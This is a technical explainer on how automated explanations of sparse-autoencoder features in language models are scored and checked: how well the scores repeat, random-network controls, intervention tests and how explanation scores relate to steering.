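Chen's new excerpts show what remains after the position cue is gone. For each of the 49 features, the test had about ten excerpts of 64 tokens, half of them cut around an activation at a random offset and half chosen at random. The table gives the average simulation scores:

| Predictions from | Stored, centred excerpts | Excerpts cut at random offsets |
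|---|---|---|
| The centre token alone | 0.720 | 0.003 |
| Jev with the right explanation | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the right explanation | 0.386 | 0.194 |
| Jev with a shuffled explanation | – | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a shuffled explanation | – | 0.019 |

Both simulators score below the centre rule on the stored excerpts and far above it on the new ones. Most of Jev's 0.331 also comes from finding the right tokens, since the within-sequence part is 0.285.

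The result for Llama is less certain. For each feature, Chen also used the true activations to find the single position in the excerpt that best predicted them. With so few excerpts, some position always fits by luck, and these predictions scored 0.171 on average. Jev beat them on 38 of the 49 features, but Llama beat them on only 25. Llama still scored higher with the right explanation than with a shuffled one on 41 features, so it was using the explanations, though not very well.

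## Checking that a score repeats

Shuffling the explanations shows whether scores depend on them at all. It doesn't show whether a feature would get the same score from a second run with different example texts. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured this for four tests: simulation, detection, fuzzing, and purity, which comes from FADE. They used SAEs for two open models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and changed one setting at a time:

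- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed text collection used to train both SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random sets of ten excerpts, each taken from a feature's 100 strongest.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original explanation and three rewordings.

For comparison, they also scored three SAE designs per model with the other settings fixed. Each of the four experiments covered about 160 to 270 features. Detection used up to ten activating excerpts and ten random non-activating ones, and Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

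### The intraclass correlation

Scores from repeated runs vary for two reasons. Some features score higher than others in every run, and each feature's own score changes from run to run. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

If the variance is 0.02 between features and 0.06 within them, the ICC is 0.02 / 0.08, or 0.25. A value of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. By the convention that van der Ben and colleagues follow, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. Their results for Pythia and Apertus, in that order, were:

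| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores repeat well when only the wording of the explanation changes, and detection scores also repeat when the explainer changes. No test's scores repeat when the example texts change, and fuzzing scores repeat poorly in every row.

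### Overlap between top-k lists

People often use scores to pick the best features for closer study, so it matters whether two runs pick the same ones. To measure this, take the k highest-scoring features from each run and divide the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. For two random lists from a pool of N features, this overlap is about

k / (2N − k)

For two lists of ten features from a pool of 250, the overlap expected by chance is 10/490, or 0.02. If the lists share one feature, the overlap is 1/19, which is 2.6 times chance.

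Across draws, the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped 0.8 times as much as expected by chance on Pythia and 1.0 times as much on Apertus. For detection, the figures were 2.1 and 1.0. With either method, almost none of the ten best features from one run would appear in the top ten of the next. Fuzzing lists overlapped more, at 6.2 and 4.5 times chance, but still shared only two or three features. When only the wording changed, detection lists shared about nine of their ten features.

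### Steady averages, changing features

An average score can stay the same while the ranking of the features changes. If three features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one run and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 in the next, the average is 0.7 both times, but the best feature has become the worst. Detection scores on Pythia followed a somewhat similar pattern. Their average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but the ICC was only 0.18.

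Comparing the explanations doesn't reveal the problem either. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variables. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this variation to the test excerpts, since the explanations barely changed.

### Noise or similar features?

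A low ICC can mean that each feature's score is noisy. It can also mean that the features have nearly the same score, so that even a little noise reorders them. The published standard deviations make it possible to estimate which was the case for detection on Apertus:

| | New draws | New paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation of scores across features | 0.05 | 0.16 |
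| Estimated standard deviation within one feature | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A feature's score varied about as much in both experiments. The ICCs differ because the features in the draw experiment had much more similar scores. The ranking of features in that experiment is still unreliable, but the lower ICC is not evidence that new draws change a detection score far more than new wording does.

Fuzzing has the same problem in an extreme form. Its averages all lie between 0.51 and 0.57, and on Apertus mostly near 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, so there is little real difference between features to detect. Across draws on Apertus, the standard deviation of a feature's fuzzing score was about 0.03, smaller than that of its detection score. With new paraphrases, the standard deviation was about 0.09, so the scores themselves were noisy in that experiment.

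### When a whole run shifts

The simulation averages were not steady across draws, and they moved in the same way on both models:

| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The two models have different features, so something common to each draw must have raised or lowered all the scores together. For example, a shared random seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of excerpts.

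Shifts like this affect the ICC. For draws, the study used the one-way form, which treats a shift of the whole run as noise within each feature. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that this form is misleading when such shifts are present. With k runs, it estimates roughly

(B − S/k) / (B + S + W − S/k)

B is the variance between features, S is the variance of the shifts, and W is the remaining noise. If the shifts are large enough, the result is negative even though the features differ. Van der Ben and colleagues take their negative values to mean that the rankings were less consistent than chance, but shifts alone could have made the values negative.

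The alternative is the consistency form, B / (B + W), which ignores shifts. Putting the published averages and standard deviations into these formulas gives a consistency ICC for simulation that is still very low, about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The top-ten lists, which a uniform shift can't change, also overlapped no more than expected by chance. Correcting for shifts therefore doesn't change the conclusion that draws reorder the features.

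### Why fuzzing did well in another study

In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69. Random error limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. If the errors in the scores and the ratings are independent, a correlation of 0.69 requires a reliability of at least 0.69², or 0.48. The highest ICC for fuzzing in van der Ben and colleagues' study is 0.35. Sampling error could account for some of this gap, but the two studies also ran quite different tests:

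| | Paulo and colleagues | van der Ben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts per feature | 100, from the whole activation range | Up to 10, from the strongest |
| Incorrect fuzzing items | Marked tokens in silent excerpts | Wrongly marked tokens in activating excerpts |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Typical fuzzing score | 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.57 |

The source of the incorrect items may matter most, since EleutherAI's scorer also failed badly in 2024 when the incorrect items came from activating excerpts. An average of 0.52 is about what random explanations scored in Paulo and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the scorer was getting almost no useful information from the explanations. The result is a good reason to distrust any fuzzing test with scores close to 0.5, but it doesn't show that the version with a median of 0.76 is equally unreliable.

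### When a score should change

The draw, the explainer and the wording are arbitrary choices, so ideally they wouldn't affect a feature's score. The corpus can reasonably affect it, because a feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature got the explanation "specific bacterial species" on the Pile (simulation score 0.87) and one about computer viruses on GitHub code (0.79). Both explanations may be right about the texts they came from, but neither covers everything the feature responds to. A feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on code may have a clear meaning only in ordinary prose.

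Van der Ben and colleagues report poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, whose texts are similar enough that subject matter should explain less of the difference. However, changing the corpus also changes the example texts, so these comparisons include the effect of drawing new examples. Running at least two draws on each corpus would separate the two effects. If scores differ more between corpora than between draws from the same corpus, the corpus itself has an effect.

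The study didn't vary the scorer. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method meant to stop SAEs from splitting concepts across features, compared scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 on a test similar to detection and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. The two models come from the same company, so they may agree more than unrelated scorers would. Correlation also doesn't measure any constant difference between their scores.

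### Comparing SAE designs

Van der Ben and colleagues find that pipeline choices outweigh SAE design, but they compare the total of four sources with one, which makes the result easier to reach. Still, the draw alone accounts for more than the design on every test. In their table, the draw accounts for 50% and the design for 2% in simulation on Pythia. The closest case is detection on Apertus, with 17% for the draw and 15% for the design.

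On Pythia, the average simulation scores of the best and worst designs differed by 0.15, while the five draws differed by up to 0.65. On Apertus, one design averaged 0.70 in detection and the other two 0.62. That lead may not repeat, because the SAE that averaged 0.70 averaged only 0.62 in the explainer experiment, nominally with the same corpus, explainer and scorer.

Testing more features reduces only some of the error in the average score. If each feature's score has an independent error of 0.05, the average over 250 features has an error of about 0.003, but a shift that affects the whole run doesn't shrink at all. Both SAEs should therefore be scored on several draws of excerpts, with the same corpus and selection rule, and the difference between their scores should be larger than its variation from draw to draw.

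The intruder test that Paulo and Belrose use removes the explainer and the wording from the comparison, though it still depends on the draw.

### A procedure for repeat runs

1. **Decide what to repeat.** To check the score of one explanation, keep the explanation and draw new test excerpts. To check the score of a feature or an SAE, also give the explainer new examples and have it write a new explanation.
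2. **Run five draws on about 200 features.** This is the number of draws in the study, where each draw took about five model calls per feature, one for the explanation and four for the tests. Two draws are enough to reveal a serious problem but give a poor estimate of shifts between runs.
3. **Look at the average of each run.** If the averages move a lot, find out why before going further.
4. **Compute the ICC in two forms.** Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency form and the absolute-agreement form, which counts shifts as error, when shifts are present. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms in all and ask researchers to specify which one they used.
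5. **Compute the overlap of the top-k lists** for every pair of runs, and average it.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap of at least twice chance as minimum conditions for a reliable comparison. The overlap threshold is lenient for short lists. With a pool of 250 features, two random top-ten lists share at least one feature 34% of the time, and one is enough to pass. Two top-20 lists must share at least four features to pass, which happens by chance about 6% of the time. Averaging the overlap over the ten pairs from five draws makes the test stricter for both list lengths.

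Ties are another reason to prefer longer lists. With ten activating and ten silent excerpts, yes-or-no answers can only produce detection scores in steps of 0.05. Many features then have the same score, and which of them enter the top ten may depend on their order in the file.

If the ICC is too low, averaging each feature's score over several runs will raise it. Averaging over m runs divides the within-feature variance by m, as long as the errors are independent. In the example with variances of 0.02 and 0.06, three runs raise the ICC from 0.25 to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.02), or 0.5, and nine raise it to 0.75. At the study's values for detection across draws, reaching 0.5 would take five runs on Pythia and 14 on Apertus.

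Using more test excerpts also makes scores more repeatable. If scores varied across features as much as they did for the Gemma features in Paulo and colleagues' detection tests, random error from the choice of excerpts alone would limit the ICC to about 0.73 with 20 excerpts and 0.96 with 200. Generating new explanations for the repeat test would lower both figures.

### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist:

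| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how they were chosen |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw noted as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the top-k overlap or both |

The list leaves out the scorer, which the study kept fixed, and the source of the negative examples. Both belong in a report, along with each run's average and standard deviation, which show whether a low ICC comes from noise, similar features or a shift between runs.

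Checking that scores repeat matters most for ranking features and for claims based on a handful of top-scoring examples. One run isn't enough for either, even if its average matches published values. Comparing SAEs also requires repeated draws, but the run averages matter more than the order of the features. A claim that explanations beat shuffled ones by a wide margin, averaged over hundreds of features, needs the least checking. A second draw is still worthwhile for simulation scoring, whose average fell below zero in one of the five draws.

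## Comparing trained networks with random ones

A feature can have an accurate explanation and a repeatable score even if the network didn't learn it. It may respond to a word only because that word always enters the network as the same vector. To find out how much of a score depends on the network's training, researchers repeat the process on a network with random weights. They train an SAE on its activations, explain and score the features, and check whether the scores are lower than the trained network's.

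Heap and colleagues did this with the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of random network:

- **All weights redrawn.** Random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This includes the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector.
- **Embeddings kept.** The same, except that the trained embeddings stay in place.
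- **Step 0.** These are the model's saved weights from before its first training step.

The comparison also includes a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random vector every time it appears. There should then be nothing to explain, because the network never receives the same input for a token twice.

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active per token. The researchers drew 100 random features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them by fuzzing and detection, with AUROC as the measure.

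### Similar scores with and without training

In many settings, the trained and randomised networks had similar scores, especially in the larger models, while the noise control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues show these results as curves, but for Pythia-6.9B they also print the fuzzing scores of two randomly sampled features from each SAE. Averaging those gives:

| Network | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
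|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Randomised, embeddings redrawn | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Each figure covers only eight features, so a difference of 0.1 could be due to chance. But the drop in the trained network's later layers also appears in the full sample of 100 features per SAE.

The scorer did no better than guessing on the noise control, whose items went through the same program. The high scores are therefore unlikely to come from clues in how the test items were built.

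Some of the printed explanations don't fit their excerpts. One feature from a randomised network is active on part of words such as "couple", but its explanation is "Polite expressions of gratitude", with a score of 0.946. Explanations and features may have been mismatched in the printed pages, so the averages above are only a rough guide.

Average scores also depended little on how well the SAE reconstructed activations. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller SAE, with twice as many features as activation dimensions and four features active per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its explanations scored about as well as those of the larger SAE.

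### Why random layers keep simple features

A random layer scrambles its input without destroying the structure in it. Suppose the input x is the kind of sum that an SAE looks for, where z lists the amounts, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are the directions:

x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The amounts in z haven't changed. Only the directions have, and an SAE learns the directions anyway.

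Real layers also apply non-linear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks. A few features could reconstruct the outputs nearly as well when the input was plain noise as when it had sparse structure. Random layers may therefore create sparsity as well as preserve it, but it is unclear from these experiments which effect matters more in a language model.

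A network with redrawn embeddings still gives each token one fixed vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. An SAE trained on a much later layer can therefore learn a feature for a single token. The noise control removes the fixed vectors, and the scores drop to chance, which suggests that sparsity alone isn't enough for a good explanation.

Features of this kind are very easy to describe. In layer 28 of one randomised network, a feature is active on the ampersand, and its explanation, which is about the ampersand, scores 1.000. In the same layer of the trained network, all five printed excerpts for one feature mention the company Procter & Gamble. The explainer missed this pattern and wrote an explanation about "fragments of words", which scores only 0.713. Yet this feature is more likely than the ampersand feature to reflect something the network learned.

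In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters made a similar point about the study's first version. One noted that single-token features are the easiest to explain automatically, and all three sample features from the random network were of this type. Another blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that features from trained networks are much better.

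In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about training. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

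The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bricken and colleagues inspected the features and focused on those that weren't tied to a single token. An average score includes single-token features without giving them less weight, and a random network has many of them.

### Measuring how many tokens a feature responds to

Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Take the excerpts that most strongly activate a feature, add up its activation on each distinct token, and divide by the total. If p_v is the share that falls on token v, then

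H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

A feature active on only one token has an entropy, H, of 0. If 90% of the activation is on "small" and 10% on "little", H is 0.33. If the activation is spread evenly over 20 tokens, H is 3.0. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of tokens, which is 1, 1.4 and 20 in these three cases.

The printed values are on a different scale. They stay below 0.75 even for noise-control features that activate on a different word in every excerpt, so the researchers evidently divided by some maximum. Anyone who reports this measure should state the scale.

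Entropy rises with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in randomised networks. Among the printed Pythia-6.9B features, average entropy in the trained network rises from 0.14 in layers 0 to 12 to 0.52 in layers 16 to 28. In the two randomised networks, it falls from 0.16 and 0.11 to 0.07 in both.

The noise control has high entropy at every depth, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning. The trained network stands out because some of its features have both high entropy and a good score. One in layer 20 responds to parts of surnames, including "Dunham" and "Jolie", and scores 0.900 with an entropy of 0.639. In the randomised networks, scores tend to fall as entropy rises.

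Splitting the printed features at an entropy of 0.4, a cut-off chosen here after looking at the values, gives these average scores:

| Network | Entropy below 0.4 | Entropy above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.93 (7 features) | 0.80 (9 features) |
| Randomised, both kinds | 0.87 (32 features) | No features |
| Noise control | No features | 0.49 (16 features) |

The trained network averages 0.85 over all its features, and the randomised networks average 0.87. Among simple features, the trained network has the higher average, 0.93 compared with 0.87, though there are too few features to be sure of this difference. More than half of the trained network's features are of a harder kind that the randomised networks lack, and these lower its overall average. The example shows that similar averages can come from very different sets of features.

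### What the result says about the tests

The ampersand feature is active on ampersands, so its explanation should score highly even though the network is random. It would also easily outscore a shuffled explanation. The result therefore doesn't show that the scoring tests are broken.

A high average score does not by itself show that an SAE has found what the network learned, though people often infer this. A randomised network can reach the same average with features that reflect only its input.

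Heap and colleagues later made their conclusion more cautious. Their first version said that SAEs may give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, doesn't rule out that SAEs find something extra in trained networks, but says that average scores don't show it. They tested only one family of models and one collection of text, and used one model as both explainer and scorer.

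### Random parts in the SAE

A different control keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs with two separate sets of directions. The encoder directions determine when each feature is active, and the decoder directions are what the features add when the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

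- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

For the explanation test, Korznikov and colleagues took 200 features per SAE from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote each explanation from up to 15 of the strongest excerpts, then classified 50 activating and 50 random non-activating excerpts. The average accuracy was 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder (0.87 in the paper's summary) and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. They conclude that a high score doesn't require meaningful learned directions.

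That goes further than the experiment allows, because the soft-frozen decoder isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the start:

0.8² + 0.6² = 1

Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted decoder can move a long way towards a useful direction.

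An explanation test depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn, so the frozen encoder is the relevant control. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Still, some features scored well with random encoder directions, which is a useful warning, especially for anyone who shows a few hand-picked examples.

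The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is also too strong for its other tests. On two of those tests, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons, even with only three training runs per version. The explanation test had one run per version, and a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 on 200 features may be chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that new SAE designs should have to clearly beat the restricted versions. For explanation scores, a large lead over the frozen encoder would impress me more than one over either decoder baseline.

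### Using the control

The control is worth running to support a claim that features reflect what a network learned, but it isn't needed to check whether one explanation fits one feature. The main extra work is training another SAE. For each version of the network, SAE training and scoring took Heap and colleagues about one hour on a single A100 GPU for the 70-million-parameter model and 70 hours for the largest.

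The random network's weights should have about the same scale as the trained network's. Redrawing them with matching means and variances does this, and so does shuffling each weight matrix. Step-0 weights, saved before training begins, can differ a lot in scale, and Heap and colleagues suspect this is why the step-0 network resembled the trained one less on some measures. Everything else should stay the same, including the SAE's settings, the texts, the explainer, the scorer and the way the program builds test items. Adding the noise control shows what score to expect by chance in that pipeline.

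The figure to report is the gap for each layer:

gap = average score on the trained network − average score on the random network

Scores among the printed Pythia-6.9B features have a standard deviation of about 0.12. With 100 features per SAE, the 95% margin of error on the gap in mean score between the trained and random networks is about 0.03, so a smaller gap can't be distinguished from zero. If both networks score close to 1, harder negative examples may reveal a gap that randomly chosen ones don't.

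The comparison should then separate single-token features from the rest. A simple rule is to count a feature as single-token if at least 90% of its activation falls on one token. The report should give each group's size and average score for both networks. A trained network may have no higher an overall average than a random one but still have many more accurately explained features whose activation is spread over several tokens.

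This rule will misplace some features. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one SAE that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts. All of them have low entropy, but predicting when one is active requires knowing the context. We can find such features by counting how often the token appears without activating the feature. A feature that is active on nearly every "the" is a single-token feature, but one that is active on only 2% of them needs a fuller explanation.

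## Testing what a unit does in the network

A feature can have an accurate explanation and reflect something the network learned without affecting the network's output. Activation tests cannot detect this because they only compare the unit's activations with the explanation's predictions, and neither depends on what happens after the unit activates.

Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero stops it from affecting the output but doesn't change its input, so its activations and its explanation's score stay the same on the same texts. Reversing the signs of those weights would also leave the score unchanged, even though the neuron would then suppress whatever it used to promote. The same argument applies to SAE features, because the SAE computes them from a layer's activations before any later layer runs.

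OpenAI pointed out this limit when it released its explanations in 2023. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same score either way.

Recording the model's output along with the activations would help, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this isn't enough in general to predict an intervention's effect. Suppose two activations, u and v, are equal on every recorded text. The records then fit a network whose output is u, one whose output is v, and one whose output is 2u − v. Raising u by 1 while leaving v alone would change these outputs by 1, 0 and 2. An intervention can push activations in directions that ordinary text never moves them, and the records contain no information about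 what happens there. The proof assumes that the network's response to unseen activations can be almost any smooth function. Anyone who has the actual network can run the intervention instead.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Huang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL in 2023. Besides checking when neurons activate, they tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way that GPT-4's explanations suggest. Their method swaps activations between two inputs:

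1. Choose a sentence template whose next word depends on a concept, and at least 30 words or numbers to fill the gap. GPT-2 XL must already complete these sentences correctly.
2. Pair the filled sentences at random to get 256 pairs, each with a base and a source.
3. Run the model on the source and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
4. Run it on the base, but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
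5. Count how often the model now gives the answer that belongs to the source.

For example, the base might be "The year after 2023 is" and the source "The year after 2000 is". If the chosen neurons carry the year, the swap should make the model answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, they don't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

| Concept | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Unit conversion | 2 miles becomes 3.2 kilometres |
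| Numbers | Comparison | Whether 1937 comes before or after 1935 |
| Verbs and time expressions | Verb tense | "Every day they play", so yesterday they "played" |
| Locations | Capitals | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" |

The researchers chose neurons at random, by GPT-4's explanations, or by how much more strongly each neuron activated on the relevant tokens than on the other tokens in the test sentences. They swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons in each layer or group of layers.

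On most tasks, editing neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as editing random ones. For numbers, these neurons did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their correlation with the relevant tokens.

This counts against the explanations more than against activation evidence in general, because the correlation method also uses only activations. That method had an advantage, though, because its activations came from the task's own sentences. GPT-4 wrote its explanations from each neuron's strongest examples in other texts, and even the best of them were often wrong about when the neuron was active.

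Single neurons may also be the wrong unit for such a test. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour. In the first layer, the 1,280 neurons with the highest correlations, 20% of the layer, accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, a swap had an effect only when it covered several consecutive layers. If a network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, changing one of them will have little effect on the model's behaviour, even if that neuron's explanation is right.

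The same can happen with SAE features that share a label, because removing one leaves the others in place.

### Intervention scoring

The swap test needs a task with a known answer for every concept, which makes it hard to apply to thousands of different explanations. Paulo and colleagues developed a more general test, intervention scoring. It checks whether an explanation fits the text that the subject model writes while a program changes the feature's activation:

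S = average of [ log p(z | y′) − log p(z | y) ]

Here z is the explanation, y′ is a text written with the intervention, y is a text written from the same prompt without it, and p is the scorer's probability. The average is over prompts. If the explanation "reputation" has a log-probability of −6 after y′ and −9 after y, that prompt contributes 3 to the average. A high score means the explanation is much easier to guess from y′ than from y.

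The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every feature. A strong enough push makes the model write the same few words whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe even if the direction is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the normal next-token probabilities, p(t), and the changed ones, p′(t):

strength = average of Σ p(t) ln [ p(t) / p′(t) ]

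Suppose the model normally gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the intervention changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The strength is 0.5 ln (0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

For each feature, the researchers took 40 prompts and cut each one off at the first token that activated the feature. They gave the explainer ten of these prompts and the next tokens whose probabilities rose most, and it wrote a short description, such as "numbers". They used the other 30 prompts for scoring. They used a search to adjust the intervention until its strength was within 10% of the target. The subject model then wrote up to eight tokens with the intervention and up to eight without it. Llama 3.1 8B was the scorer.

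Features from trained SAEs scored higher than directions from a random SAE, and they scored higher with their own explanations than with shuffled ones. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The explainer wrote the explanations for fuzzing from activating texts, and wrote a separate set for intervention scoring from the intervention's effects. The correlation therefore suggests that features whose inputs are easy to describe tend to have outputs that are slightly harder to describe. It doesn't show that a good explanation of activations is bad at predicting effects. The pattern mostly disappears in the other layers tested.

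One feature in that layer makes the model write words about reputation, so its output can be described in one word. The feature's activation explanation had a detection score of only 0.6, because the feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those texts have no simple property in common. To describe them, an explainer would have to work out what the subject model is about to predict.

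### Describing units by their output

In the usual method, the explainer sees only activating texts. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared it with two methods that use the feature's output. VocabProj needs no example texts. It takes the feature's direction v and the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token, and computes

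token scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

The model applies LayerNorm, a rescaling step, before W. The explainer reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange instead sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and shows the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

One example shows why both a feature's inputs and its effect on the output matter. The feature is active on text about competition in business, and it promotes the concept of war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two descriptions, which otherwise look unrelated.

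To test a description, the researchers had the subject model continue three open-ended prompts, each at four settings of the feature's activation. They did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then read the description and the three sets of 12 texts, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (the running total to which each layer adds its output), the judge picked correctly for 49.2% of the descriptions based on activating texts, 56.5% of those from VocabProj and 54.9% of those from TokenChange. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses at random, the share it recognises is

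(accuracy − 1/3) / (2/3)

Conventional explanations, which are based on activating texts, were enough to identify the effects of 24% of features, compared with 35% for the output-based explanations from VocabProj.

Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, which checked whether sentences written to fit a description activated the feature more than unrelated sentences did. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence worked best on both tests, and raised the input test's success rate for these features from about 57% to 67%.

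Output-based descriptions also require little computation. For all the feed-forward features in Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj needed about 140 times less computation than collecting activating examples, and TokenChange about 390 times less. The descriptions also helped find activating texts for features that had seemed never to activate. Prompts based on the promoted or suppressed tokens activated 62% of such features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers.

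Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand and found that 41% of the pairs were similar. In 23%, the two descriptions combined into a fuller meaning, as in the war example. In another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one, and in 13% the two were unrelated.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. For example, one feature is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute".

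Their agent writes both descriptions and a third that connects them. Its output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange, on a measure that rewards covering promoted tokens and penalises covering suppressed ones. However, the agent could use this same measure to revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds. It also used more than 150 times as many tokens per feature as TokenChange.

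An intervention can also expose a mistake about the input. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was really tied to the token "coff", both when it activated and when the researchers amplified it. A feature with the same label in a different layer behaved differently in both respects.

### Do explanation scores predict steering?

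Steering means amplifying a feature while a model writes, to change the output. People often use explanations to choose which features to amplify, so it would be useful if better explanations meant better steering.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE got an explanation score from SAEBench's detection test and a steering score from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In AxBench, a language model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The study steered 100 features per SAE on ten instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and five for the final score.

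The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, for two randomly chosen SAEs, the one with better explanations also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative for the two least sparse groups.

These comparisons are between SAEs, so they don't show whether the better-explained of two features in the same SAE steers better, which someone choosing a feature needs to know.

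The study then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation between an SAE's explanation score and its gain from selection was −0.07, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that the link between explanations and steering disappears for the features that steer best.

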